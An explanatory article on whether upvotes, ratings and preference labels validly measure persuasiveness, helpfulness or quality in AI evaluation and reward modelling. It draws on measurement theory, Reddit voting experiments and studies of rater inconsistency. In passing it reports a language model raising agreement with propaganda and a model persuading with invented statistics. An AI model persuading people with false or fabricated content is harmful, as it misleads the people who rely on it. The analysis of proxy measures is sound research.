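# Do upvotes, likes and ratings measure what AI evaluations say they measure?

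## What is an approval signal, and when does it measure what an evaluation claims?

An approval signal is any record that people liked, endorsed or preferred a text, such as an upvote on a forum, a like, a thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer, a rating on a scale, or a choice between two answers. AI developers gather these signals in bulk because they cost little. In evaluation, they treat a high average score as evidence that a model is persuasive, helpful or simply good. In training, they fit a second model, called a reward model, to human judgements so that it can score new outputs, then use those scores to train the original model or to select among its answers. Both uses assume that the people who approved of a text were responding to the property the evaluator has in mind.

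The Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView is a convenient place to examine that assumption. A user posts an opinion there and invites others to argue against it. *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) reprints a thread whose author thinks drivers should choose their own speed as long as they are not reckless. In one reply, a user asks how courts and insurers would decide who was at fault in a crash. Suppose this reply has three records, all invented for illustration. Its karma, which is upvotes minus downvotes, is 2. An outside rater gave it 3 out of 7 for persuasiveness. The thread's author gave it a delta, the mark a user gives to a comment that changed their view.

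Karma, the rating and the delta each measure a different response to the reply. Among passers-by who voted, slightly more liked it than disliked it. Someone with no stake in speed limits, when asked, found it middling. The person it addressed reported a change of mind. These results are compatible, because a dry point about liability may not appeal to most readers but still settle the one doubt the post's author had. But an evaluator would label the reply a failure if they used karma and a success if they used the delta. Researchers have used both signals from this forum. Tan and colleagues used deltas, while Wei, Liu and Li (2016), in *Is This Post Persuasive?*, used karma.

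### Who gives the signal, and what they are asked

Approval signals differ in who gives them, what question those people think they are answering, and whether they judge one text or compare several. The table lists common cases and includes the delta for contrast.

| Record | Who gives it | What it asks | Texts judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum upvote | Mostly bystanders | Nothing specific | One, seen among rivals |
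| Thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer | The person addressed | Did you like this answer? | One |
| Persuasiveness rating | Usually a paid rater | How convincing is this? | One |
| Preference label | A paid rater or a user | Which is better? | Two |
| Delta | The person addressed | Did this change your view? | One |

Only the person addressed can report the text's effect on them first-hand, though they can misreport it. A bystander may have agreed with the argument before reading it, in which case there was nothing to change. A paid rater is usually neither the author nor the person the text was meant to affect, so they have to guess how it would affect someone else.

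What a rating measures also depends on how the question is worded. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of experiments on AI persuasion, separates questions about agreement ("How much do you agree with the claim?") from questions about the message (how effective or well argued it is, whatever the rater's own opinion). A reader can rate the message highly without changing their mind, so the survey classifies both kinds of question as proxies.

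A choice between two answers shows which one the rater prefers, but not whether either is good. A rating shows how good the rater thinks an answer is, but one rater's 70 may be another's 50. The two formats can even produce opposite rankings. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the human judgements behind AI training, cites experiments from 1971 in which people chose A over B directly and then gave B the higher number.

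### Persuasiveness, helpfulness and quality

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a *construct* as a postulated attribute that test performance is assumed to reflect, such as anxiety or cheerfulness. In an AI evaluation, the construct is the property the evaluation claims to measure. A *proxy* is a quantity the evaluator measures in its place. An *outcome measure* is a record of the effect itself, such as what a reader believed before and after a message, or whether someone completed a task.

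Three constructs often travel under the same thumbs-up. Persuasiveness is the power of a text to change what people believe, feel or do. Helpfulness is the contribution a text makes to what its reader is trying to accomplish. Quality is how well a text meets some standard of accuracy, reasoning or clarity. They come apart easily:

- **A false message can persuade.** In an experiment that Noels and colleagues describe, about 24% of people who had read nothing agreed with the thesis of a propaganda article; among people who read a version written by the language model GPT-3, about 44% did. In another, a model that invented statistics for its arguments shifted opinions more than human-written arguments did.
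- **A correct answer can be disliked.** A tenant asks whether the landlord may keep the deposit and learns, correctly, that he may. The answer spares the tenant a hopeless lawsuit, and the tenant may well press the thumbs-down.
- **A good argument can leave everyone where they were.** Wei and colleagues gave this as one reason for preferring karma to deltas: a comment can be of high quality and change nobody's mind. That is true, but it is a reason to call karma a label for quality. They called it a label for persuasiveness.

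Unlike persuasiveness and helpfulness, quality has no outcome of its own that a researcher can record, so someone has to judge it. The best an evaluator can do is state the standard and choose judges who can apply it.

A single word can cover several constructs. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. An average of their ratings is hard to interpret because they are judging different things. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) attribute this kind of confusion to a missing definition. In *Position*, which applies measurement theory from the social sciences to generative AI, they explain that social scientists narrow a broad idea to an explicit definition before building an instrument, such as a questionnaire or a set of instructions for raters. Machine-learning researchers, they argue, often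 skip the definition, so raters supply their own.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (standard tests) for language models. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, and nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

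### Reliability is not validity

*Reliability* is the degree to which a score stays the same when someone repeats the measurement. *Validity* is the degree to which the score reflects the construct. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat both as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, and place them on one scale according to how similar the methods are. The methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity.

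Approval signals can fail on either count. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater saw "Hello" answered with a stock offer of help three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Those scores don't reflect a preference worth learning, and if a person's scores for the same exchange are inconsistent, they cannot agree closely with any other measure.

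In the opposite case, a rater always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person's scores will barely change on a retest, so they are reliable, but they measure something else if the evaluator meant "helps people finish the task". Adding more raters of the same kind makes the average more precise but no closer to what the evaluator meant to measure. The same gap exists for automatic tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that a reliable benchmark is only a means to a sound estimate of what a model can do.

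In a second dataset, PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the raters' inconsistency did not average out. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They say it is still unknown whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would behave better.

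Approval can still be a useful measure. Ghafouri and colleagues think the usual interpretation of ratings is a fair approximation when raters understand the question in the same way, hold stable views on it, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Choosing between a plainly good answer and a plainly bad one probably meets these conditions. If an evaluation claims only to measure how much its raters liked the answers, their approval is very nearly what it claims to measure, but problems arise when the evaluation claims more.

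### Three tests of validity

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, sets out kinds of evidence that can show whether a signal measures what an evaluation claims. These kinds of evidence go back to the 1950s, and three of them matter for approval.

**Criterion validity** is how well a test's results agree with an independent measure of the outcome of interest. Researchers assess it by correlating the two. If an evaluation uses upvotes to label persuasiveness, the natural criterion is recorded belief change.

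**Convergent validity** is a measure's agreement with other measures of the same construct. If karma and outside ratings both measure persuasiveness, comments that score high on one should score high on the other.

A measure has **discriminant validity** when it does not agree strongly with measures of different constructs. A persuasiveness score that rises and falls with the text's length or the author's fame is probably measuring length or fame. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can raise scores through superficial fluency or wordiness without changing the human ability under study.

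Cronbach and Meehl show how the tests work together. Suppose a questionnaire score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the score correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. No single correlation settles the question, but together they make the ambition theory less plausible, because it predicted a different pattern.

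Campbell and Fiske also warned that any score mixes the trait with the method of measuring it, so two scores can agree because they share a method. In a 1934 study that they reanalysed, schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test of the same traits. Peer ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but peer-rated courtesy and courtesy on the word test correlated at 0.13. The children seem to have rated classmates they liked more highly on several traits, which psychologists call a halo effect. Likes and persuasiveness ratings may share a method in the same way, since a reader who enjoys a text can both like it and rate it as persuasive. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between either one and a record of what people went on to believe.

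In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used 56 AI benchmarks and 53 models to test whether benchmarks that claim to measure the same concept rank models alike, and whether benchmarks for different concepts rank them differently. Often the answer was no. On BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, models' accuracy rankings were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. This may be because a model can pick the stereotyped answer either through prejudice or by misreading the passage. A shared scoring format also predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The study shows that a score can carry a label such as "bias" for years while largely reflecting something else, but it is not evidence about upvotes, because these benchmarks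 mostly score answers automatically.

Outcome measures can also be flawed. Cronbach and Meehl imagine checking a test of "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's opinion, then learning that the psychiatrist had been swayed by seeing the patient straighten a desk blotter, which made the opinion no better a measure than the test. Deltas have milder flaws. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that a delta is a yes-or-no mark from one person and almost certainly misses smaller shifts of belief. Still, a delta is at least about a change of mind, while an upvote may not be.

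### How a reward model turns choices into scores

Reward models raise the stakes, because they convert approval into a number that a training process can then pursue. Most start from pairs. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one, and the developer looks for scores that would explain the picks. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, traces to the matching of players in games. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A as

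P(A over B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A pulls ahead.

If 75 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting scores have *a* − *b* = ln(75/25), or about 1.10, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1.10)) is 0.75. Training finds these scores by minimising the average penalty, where the penalty for each observed choice is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average penalty is 0.56 at a gap of 1.10, compared with 0.69 at no gap and 0.80 at an overconfident gap of 3. If 75 of 100 raters also prefer B to a third answer, C, the gap between A and C is 2.20, and the model predicts that 90% of people would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them.

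In practice, a neural network computes the score from the text, so it can also score answers that no rater has seen. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding 100 to the scores of all three answers would leave every prediction unchanged. A high reward is therefore not an absolute grade, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy learned from comparisons.

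The prediction about A and C also depends on strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences are transitive, one number per answer captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and who the rater is does not. Real choices often violate these assumptions. If A beat B on clarity and B beat C on detail, raters who care about detail may well prefer C to A.

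A more basic limitation, which a better formula would not remove, is that the scores are fitted to raters' choices and not to helpfulness. If 75 raters picked A because it was longer or more flattering, the gap would still be 1.10. Sun argues that a reward model need only put answers in the right order, which loosens the mathematical requirements but doesn't settle what quality the answers are ranked by. Developers commonly check a reward model by testing how well it predicts choices it was not trained on. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, that is close to a test of reliability, because it compares approval with more approval gathered in the same way. To learn whether the model tracks helpfulness, a developer has to see whether people who receive the high-scoring answers get more done.

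## What moves a vote or a rating besides the quality of the text?

The quality of a text is only one cause of the approval it receives. People vote only on comments they have seen, and by then they have usually also seen the comment's position on the page, its score and its author's name. When researchers varied several of these factors without changing the text, the scores changed.

### Exposure and timing

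Reddit sorts the comments under a post by score and, by default, displays only the top 200, although popular posts often draw thousands. Glenski and Weninger (2016) point out in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* that many comments are therefore never read. These comments have low scores because nobody judged them, not because readers found them poor. Late comments are affected most, and in Wei and colleagues' data from r/ChangeMyView, earlier comments tended to end up with more karma.

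Sorting by score also creates a feedback loop, because upvotes move a comment up the page, where more people read it and some of them upvote it. Suppose comments A and B are equally good, and each gets an upvote from one in ten of its readers. Of every 100 visitors, 60 read the top comment and 20 read the one below it. Someone happens to read A first and upvotes it, which puts A on top. If A stays there for the next 1,000 visitors, 600 read A and 200 read B, so A finishes with 61 points and B with 20. If the first vote had gone to B, the scores would be reversed.

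B could still overtake A by luck, but it's unlikely to. A has three times as many readers, so it gets three out of every four new votes. B has to gain two votes on A to take the lead, and the chance that it ever does is (1/3)², or one in nine, assuming a tie doesn't change the order. An evaluator who knew how many people had read each comment could divide votes by readers and find that about 10% of readers had voted for each. An evaluator whose dataset contains only karma can't do this.

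The order in which a page lists posts affects how people rate them. Glenski and Weninger describe an experiment by Lerman and Hogg, who had people read and rate posts under several orderings. When the most popular posts came first, small early differences grew and the outcomes were highly inconsistent. Random order gave the least biased ratings but showed readers a lot of dull material, so a platform that wants to keep its visitors has good reason to avoid it.

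### Herding on earlier votes

A visible score may also influence people directly. To study this, Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a music website (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate from one to five stars and download.

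A fifth of the visitors couldn't see what other people had chosen. The researchers used each song's share of downloads in this independent group as a measure of its quality. Everyone else entered one of eight "worlds" and saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The same 48 songs started with zero downloads in every world, so the experiment recorded how their popularity developed eight separate times.

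The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. The second time, the eight worlds saw them in a list with the most downloaded song on top. Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were larger with the sorted list. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Cornell Alumni Magazine quotes Watts as saying that one song came first in one world and fortieth in another. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reports the same unpredictable, winner-take-all pattern for AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals.

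In *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the data and found that download counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after listening to it. Salganik and colleagues' supporting material fits this account, since songs with higher star ratings also tended to be downloaded by a larger share of their listeners (a correlation of 0.87). In this market, total downloads were a poor guide to quality largely because they depended on how many people had listened.

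Comments may work differently, since readers can see the score when deciding how to vote. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested this on a Reddit-like news site that they could not name for legal reasons. Over five months, according to MIT News, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to receive one artificial upvote, one artificial downvote or, in the control group, neither. Without randomisation, they could not have told whether a high score had attracted further upvotes or the comment was simply good.

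*A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* summarizes an experiment in which one artificial upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average. An artificial downvote had no clear net effect. It led to more downvotes but even more upvotes, as if readers were correcting an injustice.

The extra upvote might have changed who voted instead of what voters thought. Taylor's (2013) short account of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports that the team followed the same users over time and found little sign that the artificial votes attracted more positive voters. The same groups of users did give a different proportion of upvotes, and the team concluded that changed opinions explained at least part of the effect. If so, dividing votes by the number of readers would not fully correct the distortion here, though it would have corrected much of it in the music market.

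Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit. A program picked new posts and comments and gave each an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later, it recorded each score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote.

| Experiment | Items | Effect of one upvote on final score | Effect of one downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muchnik and colleagues | 101,281 comments | +25% | No clear net change |
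| Glenski and Weninger | 93,019 posts | +11% | −5% |
| Glenski and Weninger | 96,486 comments | No clear change in the average | −37% |

The two experiments found different effects for downvotes, perhaps because the sites order comments differently. Muchnik and colleagues' site listed them by time. On Reddit, a downvote also pushes a comment down the page, so readers who might have offset the downvote are less likely to see the comment. The Reddit averages are fragile because a few enormous scores dominate them. The result for upvoted comments also depends on the statistical test, since Glenski and Weninger did find an increase when they compared the logarithms of the scores. A single early vote can clearly affect a comment's score, but an evaluator can't apply one site's correction factor to another.

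### Who wrote it

On r/ChangeMyView, a label beside each username shows how many deltas that person has earned for changing someone's view. In *Status Biases in Deliberation Online*, Manzoor, Jo and Montgomery (2022) studied 19,965 users with this label and kept it hidden for a random half of them for about ten weeks. They compared how often users in each half changed the view of a post's author.

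On average, hiding the label made no difference, and it hardly mattered for the roughly 95% of users with fewer than ten deltas. Among the 844 users with 10 to 39 deltas, hiding it raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points, or 84%, which implies a rise from about 1.4% to 2.6%. Among the 229 users with 40 or more, hiding it lowered the rate by 2.3 points, or 41%, which implies a fall from about 5.7% to 3.3%. Manzoor and colleagues suggest that most authors see a moderate count as a bad sign and a very high one as a good sign.

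The researchers divided users into these three groups after seeing which way the results pointed, so the reported p-values (0.010 and 0.043) make the evidence for these effects look stronger than it is. Among users with at least 100 deltas, hiding the label hurt the wordiest quarter most, and the researchers infer that readers rely on reputation when there is a lot to read. That is plausible, but only 72 users had that many deltas, so each quarter has about 18 people.

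Manzoor and colleagues counted deltas, not upvotes, so their experiment is only indirect evidence about karma. It also shows that deltas are a flawed measure of how persuasive the *text* is, because an author's reputation can help persuade readers. That influence is not an error if an evaluator only wants to know whether someone changed their mind. But a model trained on the text alone would learn to associate the wording with some successes that were partly due to the author's name.

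### Agreement with the conclusion

Upvoting is also the easiest way for a bystander to show agreement. On r/ChangeMyView, where comments argue against the opinion in the post, even a weak argument can get many upvotes if most bystanders already reject that opinion.

The evidence here is observational, so it is weaker than the evidence for herding. Efstratiou (2024), in *Deliberate Exposure to Opposing Views and its Association with Behavior and Rewards*, studied four political forums on Reddit, two on the left and two on the right. He matched regulars who had also written on r/ChangeMyView with regulars who had not, using seven measures of activity such as number of comments. Those who had written on r/ChangeMyView shared news from less one-sided sources and received 2.5% to 19% fewer net upvotes per comment in their home forums.

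This gap could be a penalty for open-mindedness or a reaction to how the r/ChangeMyView participants wrote, since they used harder language and were less hostile and less confident. The two groups' scores also overlapped heavily, and much of the gap came from a few very high-scoring comments by people who stayed away from r/ChangeMyView. In r/Conservative, where the gap was smallest, it was significant on some tests but not on others.

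Efstratiou also cites interviews with moderators of r/AskHistorians, a forum that aims for accurate answers about history. The moderators said visitors mostly upvote comments that look attractive and fit their biases, while more accurate comments receive fewer votes. Moderators see many votes, but they also have a stake in the matter. A cleaner test would randomly assign readers equally good arguments for opposite conclusions and compare the votes of readers who started with different views.

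### Confident and polished style

Paid raters don't normally see a running score or an author's reputation, which removes some of these problems. Style may still affect their ratings, because it takes less effort to judge than facts take to check.

When Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) wrote *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, a single overall score from human raters had become the usual way to judge open-ended answers. To estimate how much each kind of error lowered such a score, they asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in 900 texts, most of them by language models, and another group to rate overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

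In a second experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions about tone, including one to answer cautiously and uncertainly and another to answer authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers looked for errors in the results, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each kind of error to estimate the truth. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in the assertive answers.

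By the researchers' count, the cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers given without any instruction about tone, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. Overall quality scores also rose with perceived assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, although this figure alone can't show whether answers seemed better because they sounded confident or the reverse. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own checks were not strictly unbiased. The instruction to be cautious also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so they left refusals out of the main comparison.

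The models they used are now very old, but people still respond to tone. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could accept or reject what an AI partner told them. When the experimenters added a hedge to every wrong statement and no others, acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and people's estimates of their correctness fell by 17 points. When the AI hedged according to its own uncertainty, it flagged 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Acceptance then fell by about 16 points on the flagged errors and 18 points on correct statements. Neither drop was statistically significant, but these results give no sign that people could tell whether a hedge was deserved.

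A hedge can help a user and still lower the answer's rating. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on an AI's wrong suggestions. In Hosking and colleagues' data, the answers written to sound uncertain received the lowest quality ratings.

Developers increasingly use language models as raters, and researchers now test these models for the same weakness. In one test pair from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the correct answer is that nothing in particular happens to hair and fingernails after death, while the wrong answer is that they keep growing, described as "an indisputable fact".

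Formatting may sway AI judges more than it sways people. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people compared 30 pairs of answers, each pair with one answer in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. They preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, which is too close to half to establish a preference in such a small sample. Four of the five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. Formatting and length also affect the rankings on public chatbot leaderboards, where the voters are human.

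### Do raters hold the preferences they report?

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether people who vote or rate always have a preference to express. They start from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion and to be answering only because someone had asked. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

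Ghafouri and colleagues place ratings on a spectrum from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes carry no information about what the rater values. Constructed preferences, in the middle, carry some, but the rater forms them on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind and might form different ones tomorrow. Genuine preferences stay much the same over time and across different wordings of the question. The scheme also includes measurement artifacts, where the rater misread the answer or misunderstood the task.

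To see which kinds occur in practice, they examined 44 cases from PRISM in which one person gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges.

| Classification | Example | Scores from one rater | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A stock reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | An answer that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 | 4 |
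| Genuine but unsettled preference | Agreement with a statement about insurrection | 63, 85 | 1 |

The role-model answer shows that a preference can be unstable but still meaningful. A neutral reply can seem balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which impression the rater forms first.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent cases, so their counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also had to infer what a rater was thinking from the content of the exchange. They called a rating a non-attitude when they could see no plausible basis for a preference, and another reader might judge some cases differently. Carelessness is a simpler explanation for some of the inconsistency. They reply that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with the wording and the subject. They also could not predict it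 from raters' demographics, politics or psychological traits, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

To study the flipped harm verdicts in PluriHarms (18.6% of prompts), Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50 out of 100. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters instead of from everyone, and for 11 prompts when they drew only from the less consistent half.

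This shows that a small panel's verdict can depend on who sits on it, but not that the consistent raters were right. The researchers measured inconsistency by how widely a person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, relative to that person's usual spread. Prompts on one theme can differ in how harmful they are, so a rater whose scores vary widely because they carefully separate mild requests from severe ones could end up in the inconsistent half.

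### What averaging can and cannot remove

Noisy ratings make any comparison between approval and outcomes look worse than it should. Psychologists have had a formula for this since the work of Charles Spearman in 1904. If the errors in two measures are random and unrelated, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Researchers can estimate a measure's reliability, a number from 0 to 1, by repeating the measurement and correlating the two sets of results. Suppose that ratings of persuasiveness and changes in belief would correlate at 0.80 across a set of messages if both were measured without error. If the reliability is 0.50 for a single rater's scores and 0.70 for the measure of belief change, the researchers would observe a correlation of only about 0.47, which is 0.80 multiplied by the square root of 0.50 × 0.70. Even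 a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.59. A weak observed correlation is therefore not enough to reject a rating unless the researchers also report how reliable both measures were.

Averaging the scores of more raters reduces this problem. If one rater's scores have reliability *r*, the average of *k* comparable raters has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Using ten raters instead of one raises a reliability of 0.50 to 0.91, and the expected correlation with belief change from 0.47 to 0.64.

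Averaging scores reduces only the errors that differ from rater to rater. Suppose each score is the sum of the answer's quality, an equal bonus from every rater for sounding confident, and noise peculiar to that rater. If quality and the confidence bonus each have a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 4, and all of them are independent, including the noise of different raters, then the average of *k* raters' scores correlates with quality at 1 / √(2 + 4/*k*).

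| Raters | Reliability of the average | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With 100 raters, the measure is almost perfectly reliable, yet half of the stable differences between answers reflect tone. Spearman's formula can't correct for this, because any influence the raters share counts in the formula as part of what they are measuring.

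Rewording a prompt can change individual ratings with or without changing the average, as two pairs of prompts in PluriHarms show. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the prompts in each pair to be the same request in different words. One pair asked how to find weaknesses in a closed-source app. About 22% of raters scored its two versions more than 30 points apart, but the differences cancelled out, and the averages were 48 and 49. The other pair asked how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems. A similar share, 24%, scored the two versions more than 30 points apart, but these differences tended to go in the same direction, and the averages were 80 and 65. Recruiting more raters of the same kind would not close that 15-point gap.

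Public votes are also not independent of one another when voters can see the score. In Salganik and colleagues' experiment, each world had about 700 visitors, and the differences between worlds had become fairly stable by the end, so they doubted that more visitors would have changed the results much. Visitors within a world would also have seemed to agree about the music more than they really did, because they all saw the same download counts. An evaluator with data from only one world could easily mistake that agreement for reliability.

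## Do upvotes pick out the arguments that changed someone's mind?

Most platforms record only how many people approved of a text. The subreddit r/ChangeMyView also records some changes of mind, so researchers can check how often the comments that bystanders upvoted changed the mind of the person they addressed.

The forum's rules require people who post an opinion to give their reasons in at least 500 characters and answer challengers promptly, and every direct reply has to dispute some part of the opinion. A poster who gives a delta explains what changed. A program called DeltaBot then confirms the award and adds it to a public leaderboard. Any registered user can vote on the comments. Each comment starts with one point from its author, and many never get another. *Talking to the crowd* (2015) found that slightly more than half of all Reddit comments had a karma of exactly one.

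### Deltas or karma

Tan and colleagues counted only deltas from the post's author, although other users can award them too. About 70% of discussions with at least ten replies from challengers ended without a delta from the author, even though the author had invited disagreement.

To see what set successful arguments apart, the researchers paired each one with the unsuccessful argument in the same thread that shared the most vocabulary with it, so both addressed the same person and tended to make similar points. Among opening replies, length alone identified the successful argument in about 60% of pairs, while measures of how much a reply's wording overlapped with the post's did so in about 65%. Successful replies took a smaller share of their content words from the post, perhaps because they added something new.

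In the speed-limit thread, the reply that actually earned the delta was longer than the one about courts and insurers, and argued that drivers can react in time only if they know roughly how fast everyone else is going. In general, winning arguments also contained more hedges, such as "it could be the case". They were longer and so contained more of most things, but this is still surprising given Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters gave uncertain-sounding answers the lowest scores.

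Wei and colleagues used only threads with more than 100 comments. Of the 374,472 comments in these threads, 2,056 (0.5%) had a delta. They used karma because deltas were so rare and because a good argument may change nobody's mind. To support this choice, they reported that 78.7% of the comments with a delta had more karma than the median comment in their thread.

Dutta, Das and Chakraborty (2019), in *Changing Views*, trained a neural network to predict deltas and karma together, giving errors about karma 0.3 times the weight of errors about deltas. They argue that outsiders can judge an argument's quality to some extent, but not whether it persuaded someone. A small test by Tan and colleagues is consistent with this. People who were shown two posts and asked which author would turn out to be open to persuasion did no better than chance.

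### What 78.7% means for a single comment

Wei and colleagues' figure is the share of comments with a delta that have high karma. An evaluator who uses karma as a label needs the reverse, the share of high-karma comments that changed someone's mind.

The other counts from Wei and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Deltas appeared in 886 of their 1,785 threads. If those 886 threads were of average length, about 210 comments, they contained roughly 185,900 comments. Suppose half of these comments were above their thread's median karma and half below.

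| | Above the median | Below the median |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 92,900 | 92,900 |
| Comments with a delta | 1,618 | 438 |
| Share with a delta | 1.7% | 0.5% |

Above-median comments were about 3.7 times as likely to have a delta as below-median ones (78.7 divided by 21.3), but fewer than 2 in 100 above-median comments had one. If a delta is the standard for persuasiveness, an evaluator who labelled every above-median comment persuasive would rarely be right and would still miss 438 comments that had changed someone's mind.

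Part of the problem is that deltas are rare. Even if all 2,056 had gone to above-median comments, only 2.2% of those comments would have had one. Comparing pairs of comments avoids this. Suppose an evaluator sees one comment with a delta and one without, and tries to pick the one with the delta. If they choose the comment with above-median karma, and toss a coin when both are on the same side of the median, they would be right about 65% of the time. Karma therefore carries some information about which comments earned deltas, but not much.

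The estimate assumes that half of comments are above their thread's median and that threads with deltas are of average length, and both assumptions are probably wrong. Many comments tie at the median, because 42% of comments in the full dataset had a karma of exactly one and about 15% had less. If the median is one in most threads, only about 43% of comments are above it, which raises the ratio from 3.7 to 4.9 and the share of above-median comments with a delta to about 2.0%. Threads with deltas may also be longer than average, since Tan and colleagues found that posters were more likely to change their view when more people challenged them. Longer threads would lower the share, because they would have more comments for the same number of deltas.

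### Why the link may be weaker than it looks

Comments with more karma could win more deltas even if voters couldn't recognize persuasive arguments, because posting early helps with both. In threads with at least ten challengers, Tan and colleagues found that the first two were three times as likely to win a delta as the tenth. The pattern held among people taking part for the first time, so skilled regulars arriving first can't fully explain it. One possible reason is that a poster who has already accepted a point can't change their mind about it again when someone else repeats it.

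A hypothetical thread shows how much timing could matter. Of its 100 early comments and 100 late ones, three early comments and one late comment win deltas. Early comments get more votes, so 80% of them are above the median, compared with 20% of the late ones. Within each group, karma is unrelated to winning a delta. On average, 65% of the deltas would still go to above-median comments ((3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4), compared with 50% if timing had no effect. Timing this strong would account for about half of the gap between 50% and 78.7%. Measuring the real share would require comparing comments posted at about the same time.

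To limit the effect of timing on karma, Wei and colleagues ranked only the first ten comments in each thread. They tested how well different kinds of information predicted the karma ranking. Their measure, NDCG@10, equals 1 for a perfect ranking and gives the most weight to the top places.

| Information used to rank the comments | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None (random order) | 0.564 |
| Surface features of the text, such as length, punctuation and links | 0.658 |
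| Number of deltas the author had already earned | 0.664 |
| Order of posting | 0.689 |
| Replies received and position in the discussion | 0.718 |
| Features of the argument | 0.725 |
| All of the above | 0.752 |

Even among the first ten comments, posting order predicted karma better than the surface features of the text. The argument features did better still, which suggests that voters also respond to content. But these features include a comment's similarity to earlier comments, which the first comment can't have, so some of their predictive power may also come from timing.

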